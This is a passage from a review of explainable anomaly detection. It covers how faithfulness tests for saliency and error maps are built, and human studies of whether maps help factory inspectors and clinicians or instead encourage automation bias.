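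These results show that the rebuilt images were inaccurate in places unrelated to the defects. They are weaker evidence about what caused the alarms, because the study's version of LIME did not run the detector again on the altered photographs. It replaced regions with their rebuilt versions and measured the mean squared difference between the altered photograph and the original. Only the replaced regions add to this difference, each by its own squared error, so LIME's scores only measure how much of the total error each region contains.

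The alarm, however, depends on the largest single error. Suppose the blurred outline of a screw covers 400 pixels with an error of 0.1 each, and the damaged thread covers 10 pixels with an error of 0.5 each. The squared errors add up to 4.0 for the outline and 2.5 for the thread, so LIME ranks the outline first. But the score is 0.5, which comes from the thread. In this case the damage would have triggered the alarm, and LIME's explanation would be wrong. Finding the pixel with the largest error would have shown what triggered the alarm for each screw.

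### Replacing the suspicious sound

A more direct test changes the marked part of the input and runs the detector again. Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026) did this in *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* with ten-second sound recordings of an industrial wood planer. They set aside 4,327 recordings of normal operation for training. The 3,235 test recordings included 105 with broken, stuck or unevenly thick boards.

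The researchers turned each recording into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how loud each pitch is at each moment. They trained an ordinary autoencoder to rebuild the spectrogram, and a masked autoencoder to rebuild it when small squares hid 30% of the grid. They then used six methods to map what contributed to the reconstruction error, including the plain error map and Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal activations to mark coarse regions.

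Let X₁ be the original spectrogram, X̂₁ its rebuilt version, and M a mask that is 1 in the marked part and 0 elsewhere. The test replaces the marked part with its rebuilt version,

X₂ = M · X̂₁ + (1 − M) · X₁

and passes X₂ through the autoencoder to get X̂₂. The faithfulness score is

FF = max( 1 − Error(X̂₂, X₂) / Error(X̂₁, X₁) , 0 )

If the error falls from 0.050 to 0.020, FF is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the error doesn't change, FF is 0, which suggests that the marked part contributed little to the alarm.

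The masked autoencoder was slightly worse at detection, with an average AUROC of 0.864 over five training runs compared with 0.885 for the ordinary one, but its maps had higher faithfulness scores for all six methods. The error map did best when it marked only the top few per cent, and Grad-CAM did worst overall. The researchers also compared the maps with the intervals experts had marked as anomalous in 46 recordings. The best F-score was 0.63 for the masked autoencoder and 0.55 for the ordinary one.

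### Is the replacement test sound?

Replacing the marked area with a rebuilt version makes sense for an anomaly detector. Tests of classifiers often paint the area black, but a black patch is itself unusual and could raise the anomaly score. The replacement only works if the rebuilt version is normal, and *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that autoencoders can copy some anomalies perfectly, even ones far from the normal data. If the rebuilt sound still contains the fault, replacing the original barely changes the anomaly score, so a correct map scores poorly on the test.

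The test also favours the error map. Suppose four stretches of a recording contribute 6, 2, 1 and 1 to the error. Replacing the first with its rebuilt version removes 6 of the 10 units, provided the autoencoder copies the altered recording as well as before, so FF is 0.6. The error map always marks that stretch because it marks the largest errors, whether they come from a broken board or a harmless squeal. The masked autoencoder may also score higher simply because its errors are concentrated in fewer places.

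A rebuilt stretch is also probably smoother than real sound and easier to copy. Replacing any stretch might therefore lower the error, so the score needs a comparison with random stretches of the same length. Elrashid and colleagues describe no such comparison. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) includes one for six detectors of crimes and accidents, trained on videos labelled as normal or anomalous. The researchers described each video as a graph of people, actions and outcomes, then rebuilt the detector's input with parts of the graph missing. Removing the parts that led to an outcome changed all six detectors' scores far more than removing the same number of random parts, although both changes altered the input by about the same amount.

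The choice of replacement can even determine which explanation is judged best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Back to the Baseline* for models that multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. For example, suppose the score is 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 5. Setting a to zero lowers the score by 3 and setting b to zero lowers it by 5, so b seems more important. But adding a small amount of noise to a changes the score three times as much as adding the same amount to b, so a seems more important.

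Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found the same problem in a classifier of breast MRI scans trained on labelled examples. They removed the marked patches step by step and averaged the classifier's confidence over the steps, so a lower score means a more faithful map. When they painted the patches black, six methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random order scored 0.355. When they instead made the network ignore the patches, Grad-CAM scored 0.336, a related method called HiResCAM scored 0.417, and the random order scored 0.512. Both methods highlighted the lesion in the malignant scan they show, so maps that look equally good to a doctor can differ in faithfulness.

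Elrashid and colleagues also ran a version of their test that replaced marked stretches only where they overlapped the experts' annotations. This version mixes faithfulness with localisation accuracy. If the autoencoder responded to a noise outside the annotated interval, a faithful map would mark that noise, but the test would not count it.

Even with good controls, replacing a marked area tests only whether the area mattered. If the area contains both a scratch and image grain, a clean replacement removes both, and the score falls whichever one the detector depended on. D2Neighbors could pass such a test because its maps did cover the defects. Changing only the grain throughout the photograph, while keeping the defects visible, exposed its weakness. A plant can run similar checks without an explanation method by resizing, relighting or slightly blurring photographs of known defects and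 seeing whether the detector still flags them. However, it has to guess which property to change, and for D2Neighbors that guess came from the frequency analysis.

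## Do people judge better when they are shown where the anomaly is?

An inspector with a faithful map may still make the same mistakes as one without it. To find out whether a map helps, researchers have some people judge images with a map and others without one. Both groups need to see the model's verdict, because the verdict alone often helps. According to the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 76 of 87 studies comparing people working alone with people working with AI reported positive results for AI. The effects of explanations were mixed.

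### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that maps help. Its participants were experienced factory workers and radiologists doing tasks close to their normal work.

In 2021, workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected photographs of 200 printed circuit boards, 28 of which had defects such as a missing or wrong component. They had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds a board. Each board came with a quality score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect, and that the score could be wrong. Randomly chosen workers also saw an anomaly map. The final analysis covered 26 workers with the map and 22 with the score alone.

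Senoner and colleagues had trained the model, an anomaly detector, on 200 photographs of faultless boards. Workers in both groups also saw a photograph of a faultless board, as they do in their normal work. The experiment therefore measures what a map adds for someone who already has a score and a reference image.

In 2024, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. The model was a classifier trained on 224,316 labelled X-rays, and Grad-CAM produced the heatmaps. The radiologists had no reference image because healthy lungs vary too much between patients for one X-ray to serve as the standard.

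Most of the images in both experiments were normal, so someone who approved every board would be right 86% of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy,

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of normal images judged normal + share of abnormal images judged abnormal)

which gives that person only 50%.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and map |
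|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Time per image | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | 10.7 s | 10.3 s |

The map raised the workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Workers without the map did worse than the detector alone (95.6%), because they overruled too many of its correct predictions. Of the 26 workers with the map, 19 did better than the detector. The main analysis leaves out six workers who ran out of time, five with only the score and one with the map. When the researchers included everyone, the gain was 8.1 points.

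The radiologists gained 4.7 points, with an interval from 1.1 to 8.3. Both groups found the same share of the lesions, so the whole gain came from X-rays without lesions. The formula implies that radiologists correctly cleared about 68% of these X-rays without the map and 77% with it, which would spare some healthy patients a CT scan.

Workers and radiologists handled their model's mistakes differently. Each model made five mistakes, three false alarms and two misses. Workers with the map overruled the detector in 126 of 130 decisions where it was wrong, compared with 95 of 110 for workers without the map. They also followed more of its correct predictions, so the map helped them tell good predictions from bad ones. Radiologists with the heatmap agreed with the classifier more often whether it was right or wrong, which improved their results because it was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays. They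 overruled its mistakes 50.8% of the time, compared with 57.7% without the heatmap. That difference comes from only five X-rays and may be chance, but there is no sign that the heatmap helped radiologists catch the classifier's mistakes.

Senoner and colleagues argue that the map adds no information to the AI's score, since the prediction is the same with or without it. But the location is new to the worker, and shows which of the many components to compare with the reference image. The gain may come entirely from workers having less to search. The experiment doesn't test whether they understood the detector any better.

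The researchers repeated the factory task online with people who did not work at the factory. Balanced accuracy was 72.4% for participants who had only the reference image, 81.4% for those who also had the score, and 87.6% for those who also had both the score and the map. The map added somewhat less than the score.

### A box in the wrong place

The Siemens detector made few mistakes, and the results don't show what happens when a map marks the wrong part of a defective board. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) created this situation on purpose. Instead of using a real model, they wrote the verdicts and placed the highlights themselves to control how often each kind of mistake occurred.

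Participants looked at photographs of a chocolate mould with 81 bars and had five seconds to decide whether any bar was faulty. Before each photograph, they read whether the AI had classified the chocolate as faulty or okay. Each participant did half of the experiment with only this classification and half with a red box that also marked the supposed fault. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 30 people from a university's participant pool each time, and tracked their eye movements.

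The first version had six types of fault, and some were much easier to see than others. People got 4% of the air bubbles wrong but 45% of the fractures. The researchers therefore used only fractures in the second version, and they filled the mould with copies of a single bar so that the lighting was the same everywhere. The table shows the results of the second version.

| What the simulated AI did | Share of trials | Errors, message only | Errors with box | Time, message only | Time with box |
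|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a real fault, box on the fault | 47% | 32.7% | 1.9% | 3.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Reported a real fault, box elsewhere | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% | 3.1 s | 2.9 s |
| Missed a fault, no box | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% | 3.2 s | 3.0 s |
| Passed a good mould, no box | 23% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 3.7 s | 3.5 s |
| Reported a fault in a good mould | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% | 4.1 s | 3.1 s |

Over all trials, the boxes nearly halved the error rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%, and cut the average time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. The only statistically significant changes were in the error rates for correct and misplaced boxes.

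A misplaced box led many participants to make mistakes even though the verdict was correct. They would have made none on those moulds if they had believed the verdict. But they checked the box, found sound chocolate and concluded that the alarm was false. They trusted the location too much, which led them to reject the verdict.

The eye movements support this account. When the box was in the wrong place, participants spent 1.6 seconds on the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault in 54% of trials, compared with 2.6 seconds and 75% when there was no box. Few people skipped the search altogether, but most searched too briefly, and the time they spent varied gradually from person to person.

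The same habit was harmless when the mould was good. Participants checked the box, found no defect in it, stopped early and answered one second faster without making more errors. But a box with no defect in it looks the same whether the alarm is false or the box is misplaced, so a person who stops there is guessing which has happened.

Suppose 100 faulty moulds pass along an inspection line. The system flags 90 of them and puts the box in the right place on 80. At the error rates in the table, the inspector would let through the following numbers.

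| What the system does | Faulty moulds | Let through, message only | Let through with box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box on the fault | 80 | 26 | 2 |
| Box elsewhere | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Fault missed | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 33 | 12 |

The boxes are clearly worth having here, since they prevent 21 of the 33 errors. But the system was wrong about 10 of the 12 faulty moulds that still get through. The boxes make the inspector worse at catching the system's errors, which is where a check is needed, whereas most of the inspector's errors without boxes are unrelated to the system's. The calculation also assumes that people behave on a real line as they did in the laboratory, where two thirds of the moulds were faulty.

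A better detector would misplace fewer boxes, but this may not remove the problem. Müller and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on cues that were usually right, and then did worse when a cue was wrong.

A small experiment had a similar result. In *Do Users Exploit XAI-saliency Maps in AI-supported Decision Making?*, Azadi, Schobesberger and colleagues (2025) had ten people each make 20 decisions about textile fibre production with the help of a predictive-maintenance model. Those who saw saliency maps made decisions more like an expert's than those who did not, but they also trusted the model more and looked less at the input data. With so few people, this is only weak evidence, but the shift of attention resembles the one in the chocolate experiment.

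### Heatmaps from a biased model

Unlike the misplaced boxes, which misrepresented where the fault was, a faithful heatmap of a bad model should lead a doctor to ignore the model's output. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in a 2023 *JAMA* study, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

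The participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including the chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They diagnosed two patients unaided and then six with a model's ratings. The ratings came from a reasonably accurate model for three of the six, and from a model the researchers had deliberately biased for the other three. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps of the areas of the X-ray that the model had used. These models predicted named diseases and were not anomaly detectors.

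| | Change in accuracy, ratings only | Change in accuracy, ratings and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are measured from an unaided accuracy of 73%. With the standard model, the heatmap added 1.5 points, but the confidence intervals for the gains with and without it overlap widely. With the biased model, the heatmap recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference small enough to be chance. The heatmaps for the model that relied on age highlighted signs of low bone density, which have no bearing on pneumonia. Participants could have taken this as a warning, but on average they did little better than those who saw no heatmap.

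Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the heatmap and what it is meant to convey. To use it as a warning, the clinician must recognise the highlighted area as bone, know that bone density is irrelevant here, and infer that the rating is unreliable. A worker who compares a marked component with the same component on a faultless board has much less to work out.

Everyone in Jabbour's study also saw biased predictions, and Senoner and colleagues suggest this may have lowered participants' trust in all the models. That could be another reason why the gain with the standard model was 1.5 points instead of 4.7, but it doesn't explain why the heatmaps failed to expose the bias.

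Another medical study also found that most of the benefit came from the prediction. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also had a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias, so the evidence on explanations in medicine is weaker than one might expect from the number of papers.

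### What caused this unusual day?

In the studies so far, people decided whether something was wrong or which disease a patient had. Users of an anomaly detector often must instead decide whether a real anomaly is one they care about. Schemmer, Holstein and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Towards Meaningful Anomaly Detection*, using records of New York taxi rides.

They trained an autoencoder on six hourly figures: number of trips, average distance, time per mile, tips as a share of the total fare, share of trips within the city centre, and passengers per trip. The detector flagged stretches of 2018 that it could not reconstruct well. Participants then saw eight of these anomalies and judged whether each was due to extreme weather. Four were due to extreme weather, three were public holidays, and one was neither.

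Both groups saw the previous three weeks of data with the anomalous hours highlighted, and a close-up of those hours, so everyone knew where the anomaly was. One group also saw a counterfactual explanation, which the researchers presented as "expected values". On average, about three of the six figures had a second line showing what the values would have had to be for the detector to accept the hours as normal.

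The group without the explanation was right 55% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The group with the explanation was right 70% of the time, a statistically significant difference. That group also took 26 seconds per anomaly instead of 31, but this difference was not significant.

The highlighted hours were of little use because snowstorms and public holidays both make a day unusual at a particular time, and only the direction of the changes distinguishes them. During a snowstorm, people take fewer and shorter taxi trips and tip more. On a public holiday, there are more trips at night and later more passengers in each taxi. All participants had a tutorial on recognising extreme weather, so those who were shown the expected values could compare the changes with patterns they had just learned.

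Schemmer and colleagues' study was small. They recruited 66 people online but analysed data from only 43, mainly because 17 had failed questions that checked whether they understood the task. They also removed two outliers, both from the group shown the explanation. Even if those two had got every answer wrong, their group would have averaged 64%, so removing them didn't change the direction of the result, though it may have affected its statistical significance.

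It's also unclear which part of the explanation helped, because the second line showed people both which figures to look at and what normal values would have been. A third group that saw only the names of the unusual figures would have separated the two effects.

### Warning doctors about the model

If people don't notice that a heatmap is suspicious, the system could warn them. Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) studied such warnings for a classifier for pneumonia in chest X-rays, in *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*. Their "anomaly alerts" flag unusual inputs to the classifier or unusual behaviour by it, not abnormalities in the patient. The alerts covered very high classifier confidence, very low confidence, an X-ray unlike the training data (such as a child's) and a heatmap focused outside the lungs.

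Four radiologists and four other physicians tried mock-ups on 26 X-rays while thinking aloud. The alert about heatmaps was the least popular. One doctor took it to mean that the AI had reached some brilliant conclusion in an exceptional case. The doctors often disregarded a strange heatmap, with or without an alert. A doctor who saw one over the neck and head said that it made no sense, but that the patient might have pneumonia somewhere else. This doctor kept the verdict separate from the location, which many participants in the chocolate experiment did not do.

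These doctors noticed bad heatmaps more readily than Jabbour's results suggest. Highlights on the neck are easier to dismiss than highlights on bones in the chest, and people who have to talk through their reasoning may look more critically. Eight interviews can't show which of these made the difference.

For a larger test, Radensky and colleagues kept only the two alerts about confidence. Thirty-three radiologists rated 18 X-rays for signs of pneumonia, once before and once after seeing the AI's suggestion for each. Half of the X-rays were in a set with alerts and half in a set without. The alerts did not bring the radiologists' ratings measurably closer to the correct answer, and the radiologists did not clearly prefer the system that had them.

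However, the radiologists had little room to improve, because on average they were already right about seven of the eight X-rays on which the classifier's confidence was extreme. To be sure of the correct answers, the researchers had used only X-rays on which five radiologists agreed, and these were probably the easy ones. The result provides little evidence about hard cases, and none about whether a warning would help people discount a misleading heatmap.

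### Why the results differ

The accuracy of a highlight affects whether it helps. In the chocolate experiment, moving the box away from the fault turned a gain of 31 percentage points into a loss of 25. Accuracy isn't always enough, though, because the heatmaps in Jabbour's study correctly showed the model's bias and still didn't help.

The benefit of showing the location also depends on whether the flaw is hard to find or hard to recognise, like the nodules that radiologists looked at and still misjudged. People who saw only the message made errors on about a third of the fractures in the chocolate, but a correct box reduced this to 2%, which suggests that the fractures were hard to find but easy to recognise. When an air bubble is obvious at once, a map can do little to improve people's judgments. In a patient with respiratory failure, a doctor may see the cloudy area of the lung without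 help and still not know whether pneumonia or heart failure caused it.

The two versions of the chocolate experiment suggest that when faults are harder to find, a correct box helps more and a misplaced one does more harm. In the version with an easier mix of faults, a correct box reduced errors by 14 points and a misplaced one increased them by 10. In the harder version, which had only fractures, the figures were 31 and 25. People who can't easily find a fault by themselves depend more on the box, whether it is right or wrong. The versions also differed in other ways. For example, participants could press a key to see the intact mould only in the easier one.

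Such a reference probably explains part of the contrast between the workers and the radiologists. When the detector flagged a good board, a worker could compare the marked component with the faultless board and see that they matched. A radiologist looking at a marked shadow had to decide from memory whether healthy lungs can look like that. The expected values in the taxi experiment also gave people something to compare with. But none of these experiments compared maps with and without a reference while keeping everything else the same. The workers and the radiologists also used different kinds of model and looked for different kinds of flaw, so the role of the reference is plausible but has not been measured.

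Whether showing the location helps also depends on the kind of mistake the model makes. A map can expose a false alarm but not a missed anomaly, and a mark in the wrong place can lead a person to dismiss a correct verdict. If the model has found a real abnormality but named the wrong disease, the mark may be in the right place and so not reveal the error. The average effect therefore depends on how often each case occurs. In the chocolate study, boxes halved the errors in the trials as people saw them, but when the researchers gave the five kinds of trial equal weight, the error rate was 23.5% without boxes and 23.2% with them.

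## Do novices trust the detector too much and experts too little?

The people in the chocolate experiment came from a university's participant pool, whereas the Siemens workers and the radiologists were doing something close to their own jobs. Experience could therefore explain part of the difference in how they treated a model's mistakes. A beginner has little knowledge to set against the system's verdict and may accept whatever it reports. An expert may be so sure of their own eye that they dismiss the system even when it is right. This gives two hypotheses:

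1. Novices accept wrong advice more often than experts do.
2. Experts reject right advice more often than novices do.

To test whether novices trust the detector too much and experts too little, researchers have to give both right and wrong advice to people at different levels of experience, and preferably also have them work without advice. Suppose novices misread 40% of scans unaided and 60% with wrong advice, while experts misread 10% unaided and 30% with wrong advice. The wrong advice adds 20 percentage points to the error rate of both groups. Without the unaided results, novices would look more over-reliant because they make twice as many errors as experts when the advice is wrong.

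Whether someone trusts a system too much or too little also depends on how good it is. If each decision is a simple yes or no, anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer. Let p be the share of advice that is right, a the share of right advice a person accepts, and w the share of wrong advice they accept. Then

share of correct decisions = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

Suppose a novice accepts 95% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice, and an expert accepts 85% and 25%.

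| Share of advice that is right | Novice's correct decisions | Expert's correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75.5% | 82.0% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 84.0% |

With the better system, the expert catches far more of its mistakes than the novice but still does worse overall. The two do equally well when about 82% of the advice is right, so the same scepticism can improve results below that accuracy and worsen them above it.

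Most of the studies relevant to the two hypotheses used simulated advice. The others used models built to detect a particular disease or trained on labelled X-rays. None tested a detector trained only on normal data.

### Wrong suggestions at three levels of experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide on next steps in care. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The interface also offered a heatmap, according to a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

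| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column supports the first hypothesis, but wrong suggestions misled experts too. The very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, got over half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong. When the suggested category was too high, the inexperienced radiologists followed it significantly more often than either other group.

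The other column tests the second hypothesis. When the suggested category is correct, any other answer rejects good advice. The inexperienced radiologists did this 20.3% of the time and the very experienced ones 17.7% of the time, so there is no sign here that experts reject good advice more often.

The column for wrong suggestions is harder to interpret. A radiologist could reject the AI's wrong category and still choose another wrong one, which would be an error but not over-reliance. The figures also compare right suggestions with wrong ones, without a baseline of readings made with no suggestion, and some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been difficult to read anyway. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes the experiment as well designed but cautions against applying its figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

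In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), once with the software's marks and once without. Some marks were false alarms, for instance on a harmless variation in an artery. The table shows how often readers rated the scans with false alarms as unremarkable.

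| Readers | Without AI | With a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

All three groups were about equally good without AI, so skill alone probably doesn't explain the difference with the false alarms. This is the clearest support for the first hypothesis, although it comes from only nine readers.

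Even very experienced readers can be misled, because when the tool misses an abnormality, they have no mark to check. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a pilot study from July 2026 in which ten readers read mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. When the tool failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. On normal mammograms with false marks, they did better with the tool, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%.

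Eye tracking showed that the readers' gaze settled slightly less often and for slightly less time on the mammograms with missed cancers. In the chocolate experiment, misplaced boxes similarly cut people's searches short. The report does not divide the ten readers by experience, so it cannot show whether a missing mark misleads experts more than a false one does. A study that tests only false alarms could underestimate how easily the detector misleads experts.

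### Advice to radiologists and other doctors

Doctors in emergency departments have to read chest X-rays, but they have far less training in it than radiologists. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short case description and a piece of advice. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two, in random order. Human experts had written all of it, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

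Because each physician received wrong advice exactly twice, the published shares of those who were always or never misled also give the average accuracy.

| With wrong advice | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong both times | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Right once | 44.2% | 41.0% |
| Right both times | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Average accuracy | about 50% | about 38% |

The radiologists did better, as the first hypothesis predicts. However, the radiologists' accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, and the other physicians' accuracy was about 38 points lower. As in the example with equal increases in errors, the radiologists' advantage may come from reading X-rays better, not from relying less on advice.

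Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who were wrong both times "susceptible" and those who were right both times "critical". Two cases are too few to show that such types exist. If every radiologist had an even chance of being misled each time, about 25% would be wrong twice and 25% right twice, which is close to the actual figures.

In the same study, radiologists rated identical advice as lower in quality when they believed it came from an AI system, but they still followed it. The other physicians' ratings showed no significant difference, and neither group's accuracy depended significantly on the supposed source.

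A second experiment tests more directly whether experts reject right advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) used only right advice, so every wrong diagnosis was a failure to accept it. The 222 participants were again radiologists and physicians from internal and emergency medicine. After the researchers allowed for other differences, the radiologists' odds of giving the correct diagnosis were about 2.2 times those of the other physicians. The radiologists therefore rejected right advice less often, which is the opposite of the second hypothesis.

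Some of the X-rays also had a mark showing where the suggested condition was. Marks improved the other physicians' performance by 5.7%, which was statistically significant, and the radiologists' by 3.4%, which was not. Gaube and colleagues conclude that non-experts benefit considerably from marks. But the two gains are similar, and finding a significant gain in only one group does not show that the groups differ. On the hardest X-ray, marks seemed to help the radiologists a good deal as well. The experiment can't show whether marks make people accept wrong advice, because all the advice was correct.

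### A box or a similar X-ray

Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues tested explanations for both right and wrong advice, in a study summarised in RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024). They recruited 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read the eight chest X-rays from Gaube's 2021 experiment and again received right advice on six and wrong advice on two. This time they looked at each X-ray before seeing the advice, which supposedly came from an AI system called ChestAId.

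One group saw a box around the region that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar. Three radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation.

| | Box | Similar X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnosis, wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
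| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

When the advice was right, the box led more physicians to accept it than the similar X-ray did. The difference was large for a broken rib, which is easy to overlook. The AI named the fracture for both groups, but 64% of those with the box gave the correct diagnosis, compared with 46% of those with the similar X-ray. When the advice was wrong, the difference between the two explanations was small enough to be chance, and three quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either.

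The researchers also measured how quickly people moved towards or away from the advice, which they call "simple trust" and treat roughly as reliance without verification. Boxes increased it in both radiologists and non-radiologists, whether the advice was right or wrong. Quick agreement is not always careless, because a box can also make checking faster, as Fok and Weld's drawn route does for the maze. But when the advice was wrong, physicians with boxes were faster but no more accurate, so at least some of them can't have checked properly.

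When the AI's advice was correct, non-radiologists did better with a box than with a similar X-ray only if the AI reported high confidence, and radiologists only if it reported low confidence. Prinster and colleagues suggest that a box shown with high confidence especially sways non-experts, while experts are especially sceptical of a similar X-ray shown with low confidence. But the researchers had drawn tighter boxes and chosen more typical X-rays for the high-confidence advice, so the physicians may have responded to the quality of the explanation rather than the stated confidence.

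Radiologists were also better at telling right advice from wrong. On a scale from −4 to 4, they rated right advice 1.23 points more useful than wrong advice, compared with 0.39 points for the other physicians. The main results do not show whether this made radiologists less likely to follow wrong advice, so the first hypothesis remains open.

Every group in this study saw an explanation with the advice. In Gaube's earlier experiment, physicians saw no explanation and were right about 44% of the time when the advice was wrong, compared with 25% here. Perhaps either explanation makes wrong advice more convincing. But the two studies recruited different people and may have marked their answers differently, so the comparison is only a reason to run an experiment that tests advice with and without explanations.

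### Is disagreement distrust or sound judgement?

The best evidence that experienced people reject correct advice too often comes from the Siemens workers without a map, who did worse than the detector alone. That comparison did not include novices, so it shows that experienced workers relied too little on the detector, but not that experience was the cause.

*Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024) seems at first to provide similar evidence. The participants were 12 reporting radiographers in the UK, whose extra training qualifies them to write diagnoses from X-rays. Each looked at 18 examinations of arms, hands or shoulders, first without AI help, then with a heatmap produced by Grad-CAM, and finally with the model's verdict of normal or abnormal. The model was a classifier trained on labelled X-rays.

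Where the radiographers saw an abnormality, they disagreed completely with 45.8% of the heatmaps and agreed completely with only 22.2%. Yet their majority diagnosis matched the model's on 26 of the 30 examinations. They mostly agreed with the diagnosis but disagreed with where the heatmaps placed the abnormality, so the 45.8% doesn't measure how often they rejected correct advice. Many of these coarse heatmaps may well have marked the wrong place.

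Counting how often someone disagrees with the detector isn't enough to tell whether they are distrustful or discerning. Suppose two radiographers each review 100 heatmaps, 50 of which are accurate, and each rejects 46.

| | Accurate heatmaps rejected | Inaccurate heatmaps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First radiographer | 4 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Second radiographer | 23 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

The first radiographer shows sound judgement, and the second rejects heatmaps regardless of their accuracy. Researchers can tell the two apart only if they know which heatmaps are accurate. Rainey and colleagues had no established diagnoses for their X-rays, so they used the radiographers' own majority vote as the truth. On the six examinations that all 12 radiographers read, agreement was only 0.23, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement, which makes their majority vote a weak standard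 for judging the model.

The radiographers also rarely changed their minds. In 216 decisions, they reported twice that the AI would make them change their diagnosis and 35 times that it might. The AI's verdict usually matched what they already thought, so this may not be stubbornness. All seven radiographers who saw one particular examination rejected the model's verdict on it. They also rated the image quality as poor, and nobody knows whether they or the model were right.

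The experts' trust in the system depended more on whether they agreed with its heatmap than on whether they agreed with its verdict. A poor heatmap could therefore lead experts to distrust a model whose verdicts are good. In this study, a poor heatmap lowered their stated trust, but there is no evidence that it made their diagnoses worse.

*Painting the Black Box White* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) also found that trust differed by experience. In the study, 25 cardiology residents (doctors training as specialists) and 19 specialists read 20 ECGs with help from a simulated AI, which suggested a diagnosis and gave a written reason for it. The diagnosis was right in 70% of cases. A cardiologist had written the reasons and made 40% of them wrong or not fully relevant. For atrial fibrillation, for example, the reason was the absence of P waves and the irregular timing of the QRS complexes.

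Residents and specialists began with similar trust in such systems. By the end, the residents' trust had risen significantly and was higher than the specialists', which had not changed significantly. The residents also rated the explanations more highly. These results fit the common view that novices are trusting and experts sceptical. The residents may have been right to trust the simulated AI more, because it was more accurate than the average reader. The first five cases all had correct diagnoses and explanations, which probably also raised trust.

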